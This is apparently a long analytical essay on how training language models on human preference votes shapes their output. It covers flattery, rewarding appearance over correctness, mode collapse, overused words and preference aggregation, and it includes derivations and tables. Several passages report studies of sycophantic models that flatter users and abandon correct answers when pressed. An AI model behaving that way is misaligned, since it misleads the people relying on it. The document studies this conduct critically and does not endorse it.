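Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of flattery better than the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI changed several things at once. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran one study in which people imagined a situation and another in which they chatted live with an AI system. In both studies, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. The sycophantic answers also made people less willing to repair conflicts with others, so the higher-rated answers could do them more harm.

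Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people disliked blunt accuracy more than they liked extra flattery. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. They asked each version factual questions and then pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

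About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss political questions such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. The final emails, which another AI model marked, did not differ significantly in quality either.

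These results give the critics only partial support. The strongly sycophantic version's tendency to abandon correct answers did not noticeably lower its ratings, but users were discussing matters of opinion or improving emails, so they had little chance to notice factual errors. Each person also used only one version, whereas Arena's voters see two answers side by side and might notice that one simply agrees with everything. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed small differences.

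People recognise flattery when it is strong enough. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings generally rose as the answers became more supportive, then fell when the answers became openly flattering. People mostly judged gently affirming answers the warmest. This fits the GPT-4o episode, in which users complained once the praise became absurd. Training on votes may therefore tend to produce a model that agrees with users as much as it can without their noticing.

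Warmth that users welcome can make answers less reliable. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tests original and warmer versions of models on the same questions, with and without a mistaken belief from the user. Asking both ways separates errors a model makes to agree with the user from those it would have made anyway.

### When an attractive feature is a merit

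More recent evidence comes from *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on data analysis that users had requested for their own work. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that people who compare answers only to see which is better are easily fooled, while people trying to debug a program end up using the model that helps them fix it fastest. In DSArena, each user uploads data and a question, and two agents write reports, typically about 13 pages long. The user then picks the better report without knowing which model produced it. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

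In a sample of 500 comparisons, people chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of eligible cases, while three AI judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. Across all 2,038 votes, however, people chose it only 57.2% of the time. Sun and colleagues do not explain why the two human rates differ. If they drew the sample at random, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 57.2% rate is the safer estimate because it uses more votes.

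A preference for figures is not necessarily a mistake. A chart can show a trend or outlier that a reader would miss in a column of numbers, and someone who commissions an analysis needs to understand its results. Sun and colleagues excluded decorative images from their count and counted each panel of a diagnostic chart separately, so a report that checked its results in four ways could gain four figures. Some people who voted for reports with more figures were therefore probably voting for more thorough work.

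A feature improves an answer only if it serves the answer's purpose. Headings help readers find their way through a 13-page report but add nothing to a three-sentence reply. Extra length is useful if it supplies a missing step, and a confident tone is useful if the answer is right. Voters who reward these features whether or not they help are rewarding appearance. Neither a count of headings or figures nor a win rate can show whether voters favored a feature because it helped.

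Sun and colleagues estimated how each feature affected a report's odds of winning, holding the models' identities and eight other features fixed. A typical increase in the number of figures multiplied the odds by 1.68. Longer reports won 68% of the raw comparisons, but word count had no clear effect after the adjustment. Reports that took longer to produce still won more often, with an odds ratio of 1.59. Extra running time does not make a page more attractive, so these users were probably rewarding thoroughness to some extent. But the adjustment did not include a measure of correctness, and agents that draw more figures may also do better analysis.

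The most direct test comes from 37 comparisons in which the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in only 15 (40.5%), while the AI judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. In one case, the user preferred a report with stronger charts on the time until an event occurred. Two of the judges explained that the other report had properly handled subjects for whom the event had not yet happened, and had not treated the lack of a clear difference between groups as proof that they were the same. A reader without statistical training could easily miss both points.

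The 37 cases are too few to show that people favour good figures over correctness, since the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. The AI judges also decided which reports were more correct, so their scores are higher partly because they were measured against their own judgments. But if those judgments were right, these users were no better than chance at choosing the more correct analysis when the other had better figures, even though the data and the question were their own.

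## The case that optimising for votes makes outputs bland

Critics who say that votes make AI writing bland worry less about voters' mistakes than about training a model to please as many voters as possible. A vote can be reasonable on its own, yet training on thousands like it can lead to a bad result. A tenant may sensibly prefer a polite letter to an eccentric one, but a model trained on many such choices may write much the same polite letter for everybody.

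### Pooled preference and quirks

Nathan Lambert argues in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, that "aggregate preferences suppress quirks" because developers optimise for an average user even though users disagree about what good writing is. Lambert thinks the best writing depends on voice and openly takes a side. It also takes longer to read, and most people who use ChatGPT want to extract information quickly. Companies often pay for training data per item, which gives the people who produce it a reason to move on from anything rich or complicated.

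The writer Gwern Branwen made a similar complaint about the models of 2024 in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*. Branwen says that benchmarks such as Arena drive models towards "the lowest common denominator" by rewarding mass popularity. According to Branwen, ordinary people asked to rate poems do prefer those from models trained to please. Branwen sees a place for such poems, as there is for comfort food, but objects to models that can write nothing else.

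Quirky answers do badly in votes partly because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose ten people compare a plain wedding speech with an odd one. If three love the odd speech and seven find it slightly annoying, it loses 7 to 3, however much the three love it.

Lambert also blames dull AI writing on causes that have little to do with votes. Developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, style is hard to measure, and companies make more money from coding than from prose. The dullness alone therefore does not show that votes caused it.

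### Sameness, stock phrasing and low quality

People who call AI writing bland may be complaining about sameness, stock phrasing or low quality, and these can occur separately.

Sameness can only be judged across several answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and replied each time that the coffee had filed a police report because it got mugged. The joke is passable for someone who asks once, but the repetition is a problem for someone who wants five jokes. When this loss of variety among answers to one prompt happens during training after the base stage, researchers call it diversity collapse or mode collapse.

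Stock phrasing is the repeated use of the same words in answers that otherwise differ, such as "delve" and "intricate" in AI-written science. An answer is low quality if it serves its purpose badly. A thousand tenants in one city who ask for the legal deadline should all get the same date, so identical answers can be excellent. A model that produces random words has plenty of variety and no stock phrases, but it is useless.

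Voters cannot tell when a model gives everyone similar answers, because each compares only one answer from each model. A thousand people could vote for the coffee joke without any of them knowing that the other 999 had received it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where every answer can score well while variety falls, because the usual measurements do not cover the answers as a group. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen suggests that the problem persists because the default answers look better and the loss of variety shows only across many of them.

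### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues trace diversity collapse to typicality bias, a preference among raters for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore choose the more familiar wording even when two answers are equally good.

They use the base model to measure how familiar an answer is. Because it learned from an enormous amount of text, it gives common ways of writing a higher probability than unusual ones. They then assume that the reward model's score for an answer, y, has two parts:

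r(y) = q(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here r(y) is the reward, q(y) is the answer's true quality and p₀(y) is its probability under the base model. The weight α is the strength of the bias, and a positive α gives familiar answers a bonus. If α is zero, the reward measures only quality.

Better reward models would not remove the bonus, because a model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data would not help either, for the same reason that extra voters cannot correct a mistake they all share.

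Preference optimisation raises the average reward while the KL penalty charges the model for moving away from the base model. If p(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, training tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of:

r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y))

At the best possible balance, the model cannot gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. That happens only when the expression above has the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives:

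p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 100%. The last step is to substitute the two-part reward. The familiarity bonus becomes exp(α log p₀(y)/β), which is the same as p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p₀(y) already in the formula gives Zhang and colleagues' result:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

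Whenever α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them. Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the base model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With an illustrative α of 0.5, training has these effects:

| Joke | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% | 95% |
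| B | 30% | 27% | 4.4% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 0.4% |

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 6, so joke A's share is 0.5⁶ divided by the sum of 0.5⁶, 0.3⁶ and 0.2⁶. Without the bias, the shares would have stayed at 50%, 30% and 20%.

The raters' bias in this example is mild. Joke A's bonus over joke B is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.26, so raters would choose A over B only 56% of the time. Few people reading the individual votes would notice the bias.

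Real differences in quality can outweigh the bias. If joke B would win 62% of votes against A on quality alone, the trained model would tell B about 86% of the time with β at 0.1. Typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a tiebreaker, therefore matters most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

### Estimating the bias

To find out whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

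More typical answers tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated effect of typicality, α, was 0.57 when the base model was Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when it was GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were between 1.42 and 1.47 to 1, a probability of about 59%.

These estimates are on a different scale from the 0.5 in the joke example, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, and joke A's share would rise from 50% to only 51%.

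The bias can still do harm, because long answers can differ enormously in total probability. If a reward model learned the HelpSteer bias exactly, training with β at 0.1 would raise those odds, between 1.42 and 1.47, to the tenth power. The odds of producing the more typical answer rather than the other would then be 33 to 47 times what they were in the base model. The HelpSteer result therefore supports a strong push towards typical wording, but not the specific exponent obtained by putting 0.57 into the formula.

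Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearer or better organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of what Zhang and colleagues count as bias may be a preference for good writing.

In a simpler check on four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 52% to 62% of the time. This is weaker evidence about people because the check did not match answers for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

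### How training inflates majorities

Training can exaggerate any preference that most raters share, whatever the reason for it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits their choices will score A above B by log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Putting that difference into the formula for the trained model gives:

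odds of A after training = odds of A in the base model × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the tenth and the hundredth power. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5. Raised to the tenth power, they become about 58 to 1. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time. Other majorities grow as follows, again from an even start:

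| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

With β at 0.1, the odd wedding speech, which three people in ten preferred, would appear about once in 5,000 outputs. The result changes if the base model produces one answer more often than the other, but the majority's choice may still end up more common. If the base model gave A only 10% of the time and 60% of raters preferred it, A would still make up 86% of outputs after training.

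The same arithmetic applies to the joke example. If typicality bias leads raters to choose joke A over joke B 56% of the time, the odds are about 1.3. Training raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives about 13. The base model already told A more often, by 5 to 3, so the trained model tells A about 21 times as often as B.

These figures describe the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training may not reach. They also concern only a choice between two options, so a model that writes rhyming poems 98% of the time can still write many different rhyming poems.

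Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would reduce variety further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes Xiao and colleagues' result that, without the penalty, the ideal model always gives the answer with the highest reward. If 51% of raters preferred one of two answers, the model would give that answer every time. The penalty preserves some variety, but at the usual settings it preserves too little for the model's answers to match the raters' preferences.

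If β were 1, a model that started out equally likely to give either of two responses would end up giving them in exactly the proportions that raters preferred them, which is not always desirable. If 80% of raters preferred a letter with the right deadline to one with the wrong deadline, the model would put the wrong deadline in one letter out of five.

Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into one part that rewards variety and another that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that developers can adjust them separately. They tested this on a small model, Mistral 7B, by asking for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After standard preference training, the model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. With the split penalty, the names and relatives varied more and the stories remained readable.

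The model did best at a setting between standard training and faithfully copying the raters' split, and beyond that setting quality began to fall. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this may be because some disagreement among raters is error. In the data they used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been random. If 60% of raters recognise the right deadline and the other 40% get it wrong, a model that gives the right deadline 98% of the time has improved on its raters, as a majority vote improves on individual voters in Condorcet's theorem.

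The same process removes harmless variety. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms, neither of which people strongly prefer. If 52% of raters happen to favour one, neither word is wrong, but the trained model will use the favoured one much more often.

### The experiments on overused words

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward tested whether small preferences of this kind could explain AI models' favourite words. Their first attempt, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), was inconclusive. They showed participants in India pairs of scientific abstracts, one with words that ChatGPT overuses and one without. When the first sentence contained "delve", people chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also thought that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words had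 made some abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward (2025) made a second attempt in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looking for words that became more common after Meta's Llama 3.2 3B base model went through further training, including preference optimisation. The base and trained models both continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts written in 2020. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the trained model's, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, although 0.6 represents only about one use in the base model's sample.

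Juzek and Ward then had the trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They threw out versions containing the best-known AI words, such as "delve". They made 30 pairs of similar length from the rest, with one version containing many of the words that had become more common and the other containing few. They asked 400 people which version they preferred, recruiting mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half the participants failed attention or speed checks, which left 4,039 choices.

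People chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. They chose it 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to readers, as "delve" had, but say they would need more data to confirm it.

The overall preference is less certain than it first appears. In a simple test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 1%, but that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made as many as 20 of them and there were only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report a very strong result from it, but their test appears to compare 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points,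 so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

If the preference is real, training could amplify it considerably. A 52.4% majority has odds of 1.10. From an even start, the favoured version would reach 72% with β at 0.1, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.01. The same odds would multiply the use of a rare word by 2.6 with β at 0.1, and a β of just under 0.03 would produce the 29-fold increase in "underscore". However, this calculation attributes to one word the effect of a whole abstract of such words, so the true preference for any single word is probably smaller.

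Reward models can add to the amplification by exaggerating what raters like. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time across several public preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data produced scores that correlated strongly with length. They could similarly exaggerate a slight preference for certain words, although Juzek and Ward did not test for this.

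Their experiment involved no training, so it cannot show that raters' choices caused the overuse. The two Llama versions also differed in other ways, including training to follow instructions. How much each stage of training narrows a model's output has to be measured separately. The word "nuanced" is especially hard to explain this way, because its use increased more than that of any other word in the comparison, yet these participants tended to reject abstracts containing it. Llama's raters may have felt differently, perhaps because they worked before people began to associate such words with AI.

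The experiment also doesn't show why people might prefer these words. Hurried raters may treat them as a sign of careful work, which would make this another case of rewarding appearance, or raters may simply like the words. In earlier work, Juzek and Ward compared varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that "delve" is common in the English of the countries where raters live. Nobody checked whether the abstracts with more of the overused words were worse summaries of the research.

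### Narrower answers and worse answers

Both derivations predict that training on preferences will narrow a model's range of answers, but neither shows that the answers it favours are worse. In the joke example, the three jokes are assumed to be equally good, so someone who hears only one loses nothing if it is always joke A. In Slocum and colleagues' calculation, the majority may be right. To show that training makes individual answers worse, critics need evidence that raters prefer worse answers.

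Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs for 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program only if it ran without errors, and treated two programs as different only if they produced different outputs. Preference-trained models wrote less varied working programs, but they wrote so many more of them that users had a wider choice overall.

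Shypula and colleagues found a similar advantage for preference-trained models in creative writing, using 100 story prompts. That result is weaker evidence against Lambert and Branwen, because an AI model judged both the quality of the stories and how much they resembled each other. If similar training had given the judge the same preferences, it might rate a conventional story highly for the features that the critics dislike. Running without errors is also a low standard for a program, since a program can meet it without being one that anyone would want to use.

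In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared how the base and chat versions of Llama 2 answered open-ended questions. The chat model's answers varied less from one to the next, but a single chat answer could cover more points of view than a single base answer. Material that appeared only in the base answers was usually unhelpful. On controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long and more often presented both sides, whereas the base model usually picked one.

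This is a good reply to the charge that training suppresses information, but Lambert's complaint is about voice. An answer that fairly presents both sides helps someone who is trying to make up their mind. The same balance would be a fault in an opinion column, where it is what Lambert calls forced neutrality.

High scores do not require sameness, either. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a training method that favours unusual answers as long as they also score well. Across 16 stories written for the title "The Eyes of the World", a model trained this way used almost twice as many different words as one trained in the standard way, with a similar average reward. Some of the variety also survives ordinary training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, with a probability for each, variety in creative writing rose to 1.6–2.1 times its usual level.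 Branwen reported in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) that asking models to brainstorm many options and then choosing among them had made it possible to "curate good stuff" from their output.

Sameness can be a problem even when no single answer is bad. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer benefited, but an editor choosing stories for a magazine would have had less variety to choose from. Pairwise votes would reflect the improvement in individual stories but not the loss of variety.

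For many everyday requests, plain and predictable writing is also what people need. Lambert concedes that literary prose would be worse for most of his uses of AI, since he wants to take in the information and move on. A tenant asking for her deposit back is probably better off with the same polite letter everyone else gets, since the landlord won't care whether it has a distinctive voice.

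## The case that there is no single quality to track

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare two attempts at completing a rhyme with the lines "Off with your ..." and "Dance till your ...". One model wrote that it did not recognise the rhyme, asked for more details, suggested "Off with your hat, / Dance till your feet feel flat" and closed with another caveat. The other wrote only "Off with your shoes, / Dance till you lose!" All seven people found the first answer more qualified (it had more reservations) and the second more direct. But they disagreed about which was better overall, with two choosing the first and five the second.

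These people saw the same two features but apparently disagreed about how much each one mattered. Pluralists about quality think many votes are like this, because people want different things from the same answer. The short rhyme won 5 to 2, so it counts as the better answer, even though it was the worse one for two of the people. A score that pools thousands of such votes may not match any one person's taste.

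More careful voting would not solve this problem, since all seven people could already tell which answer was cautious and which was direct.

### Same features, different priorities

Cao and colleagues separate perception, which is how a judge compares two answers on each feature, from prioritisation, which is how much each feature counts towards the final choice. Their formula for a choice between answers A and B, simplified to two features, is:

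P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)))

Each d is 1 if A has more of the feature and −1 if B does, and each w is the weight the judge gives the feature. In the rhyme example, d is 1 for caution and −1 for directness. A judge who gives caution a weight of 0.5 and directness a weight of 1.5 would choose the cautious answer 27% of the time. A judge with the weights swapped would choose it 73% of the time, despite seeing the same differences.

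Across 23 comparisons, any two of the seven people agreed about features 92.3% of the time but about the better answer only 62.1% of the time. Cao and colleagues picked 21 of the comparisons because AI judges had disagreed about them, so this gap does not show how often people in general agree about features but disagree about the better answer. They also asked people about only two or three features in each comparison, so other features may have influenced the choices. The short rhyme, for example, changed "your" to "you", which could have bothered someone who wanted the given words kept.

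Cao and colleagues also tested 21 AI judges on 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 features. Excluding two small models that strongly favoured whichever answer came second, judges that chose different winners still agreed about features 85.9% of the time. But this figure covers only the 22% of feature comparisons in which both judges gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. When the researchers counted "no clear difference" as a third possible verdict, the judges agreed less about features (an average kappa of 0.43) than about winners (0.49).

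The evidence that AI judges have different priorities is stronger. Weights estimated from one half of a judge's choices closely matched those from the other half, but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The study had too few human votes to estimate people's weights in the same way.

Some of the human disagreement was probably about what the prompt meant. One user wrote "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?", and the seven people compared an answer that treated this as a joke with one that corrected the sum. Four preferred the joke, one preferred the correction, and two did not choose. The person who typed the question presumably knew whether it was a joke. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they should be less uncertain about this than outside raters. But the problem remains in training, because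 a reward model that sees only the text must give each answer one score, regardless of who asked or why.

### Taste treated as noise

Gwern Branwen argues that developers treat differences in taste as noise. Branwen asked the developer of an image generator how much of the variation in its paid ratings reflected the tastes of individual raters. The developer did not know and seemed never to have considered the question. A senior employee of a language-model company gave much the same reply. Branwen suspects that many companies throw away the record of who gave each rating.

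Without a record of who gave each rating, a developer cannot distinguish a rater with unusual taste from one who clicks at random. Suppose one rater in five always prefers strange poems to conventional ones. Anonymous ratings from this group would look the same as ratings from people who all prefer conventional poems but choose the wrong one a fifth of the time. Names would show that the same raters chose the strange poems each time. Branwen thinks hiring professional editors would not solve the problem, because pooling their tastes would only produce a different average.

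Two conversations are weak evidence about how the industry stores its data. But the usual way of collecting ratings makes individual taste hard to study, because only a few people rate each answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected much denser ratings in their Infinity-Chat dataset. For each of 50 real requests with no single right answer, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers per request and mark their preference as strong or weak, which added 12,500 comparisons.

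People often disagreed about which answer was better, and the pattern of disagreement varied widely between pairs of answers. An average doesn't show these patterns. An answer averages 3 if all 25 people give it a 3, but also if twelve give it a 1, twelve give it a 5 and one gives it a 3. Someone choosing a wedding speech would want to know whether the raters had agreed or split.

Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average preferences with scores from reward models and AI judges. The scores matched those preferences less well where people disagreed more. On the pairwise comparisons, the best of six reward models had a correlation of 0.40 with people's average preference across all 500 pairs, but only 0.17 across the 325 pairs on which people disagreed most. The match was also worse for answers that people considered similar in quality.

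Part of this decline would occur with any judge. When people are almost evenly divided, their average preference is close to neutral on every pair, so chance accounts for much of the remaining variation. If 25 people choose between two answers, chance alone typically moves the result by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Even a second panel of 25 people would predict the first panel's average less well on the most disputed pairs.

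The mismatch still matters for training. Suppose people like two answers equally on average, but a reward model scores one of them 0.3 points higher. This small error is equivalent to predicting that 57% of raters would choose that answer. But if the two answers started out equally common, training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 would make the favoured one about 20 times as common as the other. Roughly half of users would then rarely get the answer they prefer, with no gain in average satisfaction.

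### Distortion

Even a perfect record of everyone's votes would leave out how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction a training method can lose as a result. They borrowed a measure called distortion from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting:

distortion = best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction delivered

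The numerator is how satisfied a developer could make people by knowing exactly how much each person liked each answer, while still giving everyone the same answer or mix of answers. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could have been twice as satisfied in the worst case.

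Suppose 100 tenants ask what their tenancy agreement means, and a model can explain it in formal or plain English. Seventy tenants read English fluently and slightly prefer the formal version, which gives them a satisfaction of 0.6 out of 1, compared with 0.5 for the plain one. The other thirty are still learning English. The formal version is almost useless to them, at 0.1, while the plain one gives them 0.9. The averages are:

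- formal version: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45
- plain version: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

The plain version is better on average, but if everyone votes for the version they prefer, the formal one wins 70 to 30. A model that then gave everyone the formal version would have a ratio of 0.62/0.45, or about 1.4.

Real people do not always vote for the answer they like more, especially when the difference is small. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry formula:

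P(choosing x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the person's satisfaction with an answer, from 0 to 1, and s measures how reliably votes follow differences in satisfaction. (Gölz and colleagues write β for s, which has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The tenants would vote as follows:

| Value of s | Fluent readers choosing formal | Learners choosing plain | Formal version's share of all votes |
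|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 98% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.99% | 62% |
| No inconsistent votes | 100% | 100% | 70% |

When s is 5, the fluent readers barely care which version they get, so many of their votes cancel out. The learners nearly always vote for the plain version, so it wins. When s is 20, even a slight preference usually decides a reader's vote, so the formal version wins. The more consistently people vote for the version they prefer, the less their votes show how strongly they prefer it.

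Collecting votes from more people would not help. If every tenant in a second group preferred the formal version by only 0.024 points, that version would again get 62% of the votes with s at 20, but this time it should win. If each person votes only once, the two groups produce the same results, so no method of counting can determine which version to choose. Repeated votes from each person could distinguish the groups, because individual learners would choose the plain version every time. But a person who sees the same pair twice may just repeat the first answer, which adds no information about how strongly they prefer it.

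Gölz and colleagues proved limits on the distortion of several training methods. One is the usual loop of reward model and training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Another, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. For large s, and with unlimited votes, the limits are roughly these:

| Method | Distortion if training can move the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay near its starting point |
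|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least s, at most a constant times s² | grows at least exponentially with s, and can be unlimited |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| Any method, with one vote per person | at least s/2 | at least s/2 |

The exact lower limit on distortion for any method is (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)), which is about 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.5 when s is 5. When s is 5, any method would give some group of users only about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. RLHF can do far worse, particularly when the way developers choose pairs for comparison makes some answers more likely to appear together. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut that trains on votes without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

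Nash learning is the safest of these methods, but it does not fix the tenants' problem. If there are only two versions and s is 20, it would pick the formal one, because that version wins the vote.

This problem can also affect leaderboards. Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's votes, which Gölz and colleagues say is effectively the same as ranking models by the share of comparisons they win. A model that most people like slightly more can therefore rank above one that a minority finds far more useful. When RLHF fits a reward model the same way, its scores describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user.

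These are worst cases, and ordinary groups of users may lose much less. The calculation also assumes that one person's 0.6 is worth the same as another's, which nobody can check directly. It supports pluralism less than it first appears to, because it treats average satisfaction as the one quantity worth maximising. Someone who thinks there is no single quality to track has no more reason to accept that average than a vote count.

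### Where people share a standard

On many tasks, people want the same thing. A parent who asks how much medicine to give a child may prefer a warm answer or a brief one, but wants the right dose either way. A program that crashes is useless even to someone who likes how its code is commented. Pluralists can accept that differences in taste do not excuse such errors. Cao and colleagues use "subjectivity" only for judgements with no single correct answer, and point out that evidence can settle many factual disagreements.

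One of their own comparisons shows why a shared standard has to be separate from the vote. A user asked how to make 1,000 by adding eight 8s. All seven people preferred an answer that gave the sum as 888 + 88 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8. Six of them also judged its final answer more correct than the other model's, and the seventh gave no verdict. But the sum, as printed in the study, has one 8 too many and comes to 1,008. The losing answer was also wrong and used multiplication and subtraction, so people may well have picked the better of the two.

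Some apparent differences in priorities may also be disagreements about facts. When AI judges chose different winners, they agreed about which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but about which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. If two judges disagree about which answer is more accurate, at least one is mistaken, and changing how much weight they give to each criterion would not correct that mistake.

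Open-ended questions can have wrong answers too. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort a large set of short chatbot requests, and it classed about three-quarters of them as allowing several valid responses. Nearly a quarter of these requests involved explaining a concept, which a model can do well in many ways but can also get wrong. In another of Cao and colleagues' comparisons, a user asked how to look after themselves following a tooth extraction. Four people preferred an answer that recommended flossing and avoiding a dry mouth, two preferred one that referred the user to a professional, and one did not choose. Whether flossing is safe at that point is a medical question, and the answer doesn't depend on how people feel about the tone of the advice.

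Most requests involve both standards that all users share and standards that vary between users. Every tenant who wants her deposit back needs the correct legal deadline, but some want a stern letter and others a friendly one. How much an error matters can also depend on the reader, since a rough conversion from ounces to grams may be fine for someone making a stew but not for someone working in a laboratory. The pluralist argument is strongest among answers that meet the shared standards.

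### What personalised models would change

If people want different answers, a model could give them different answers. In the tenancy agreement example, giving fluent readers the formal version and learners the plain one would raise average satisfaction to 0.69, from 0.62 with the best single version. The gain is larger in an example from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026). It has two answers and two equally common types of user, and each type is fully satisfied by a different answer and not at all by the other. Any single answer or mix of answers gives an average of 0.5, while a model that can tell the users apart achieves 1.

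Many chatbots already have information they could use for this, such as a user's settings and the memory of past chats. But people belong to several groups at once. A tenant may also be a lawyer, be learning English and be in a hurry. Ten overlapping groups allow up to 1,024 combinations, so a separate model for each would have very few votes to train on. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns all the groups' preferences together, using one vote per person. It aims for answers that no group would, on average, vote to replace with some other fixed mix of answers.

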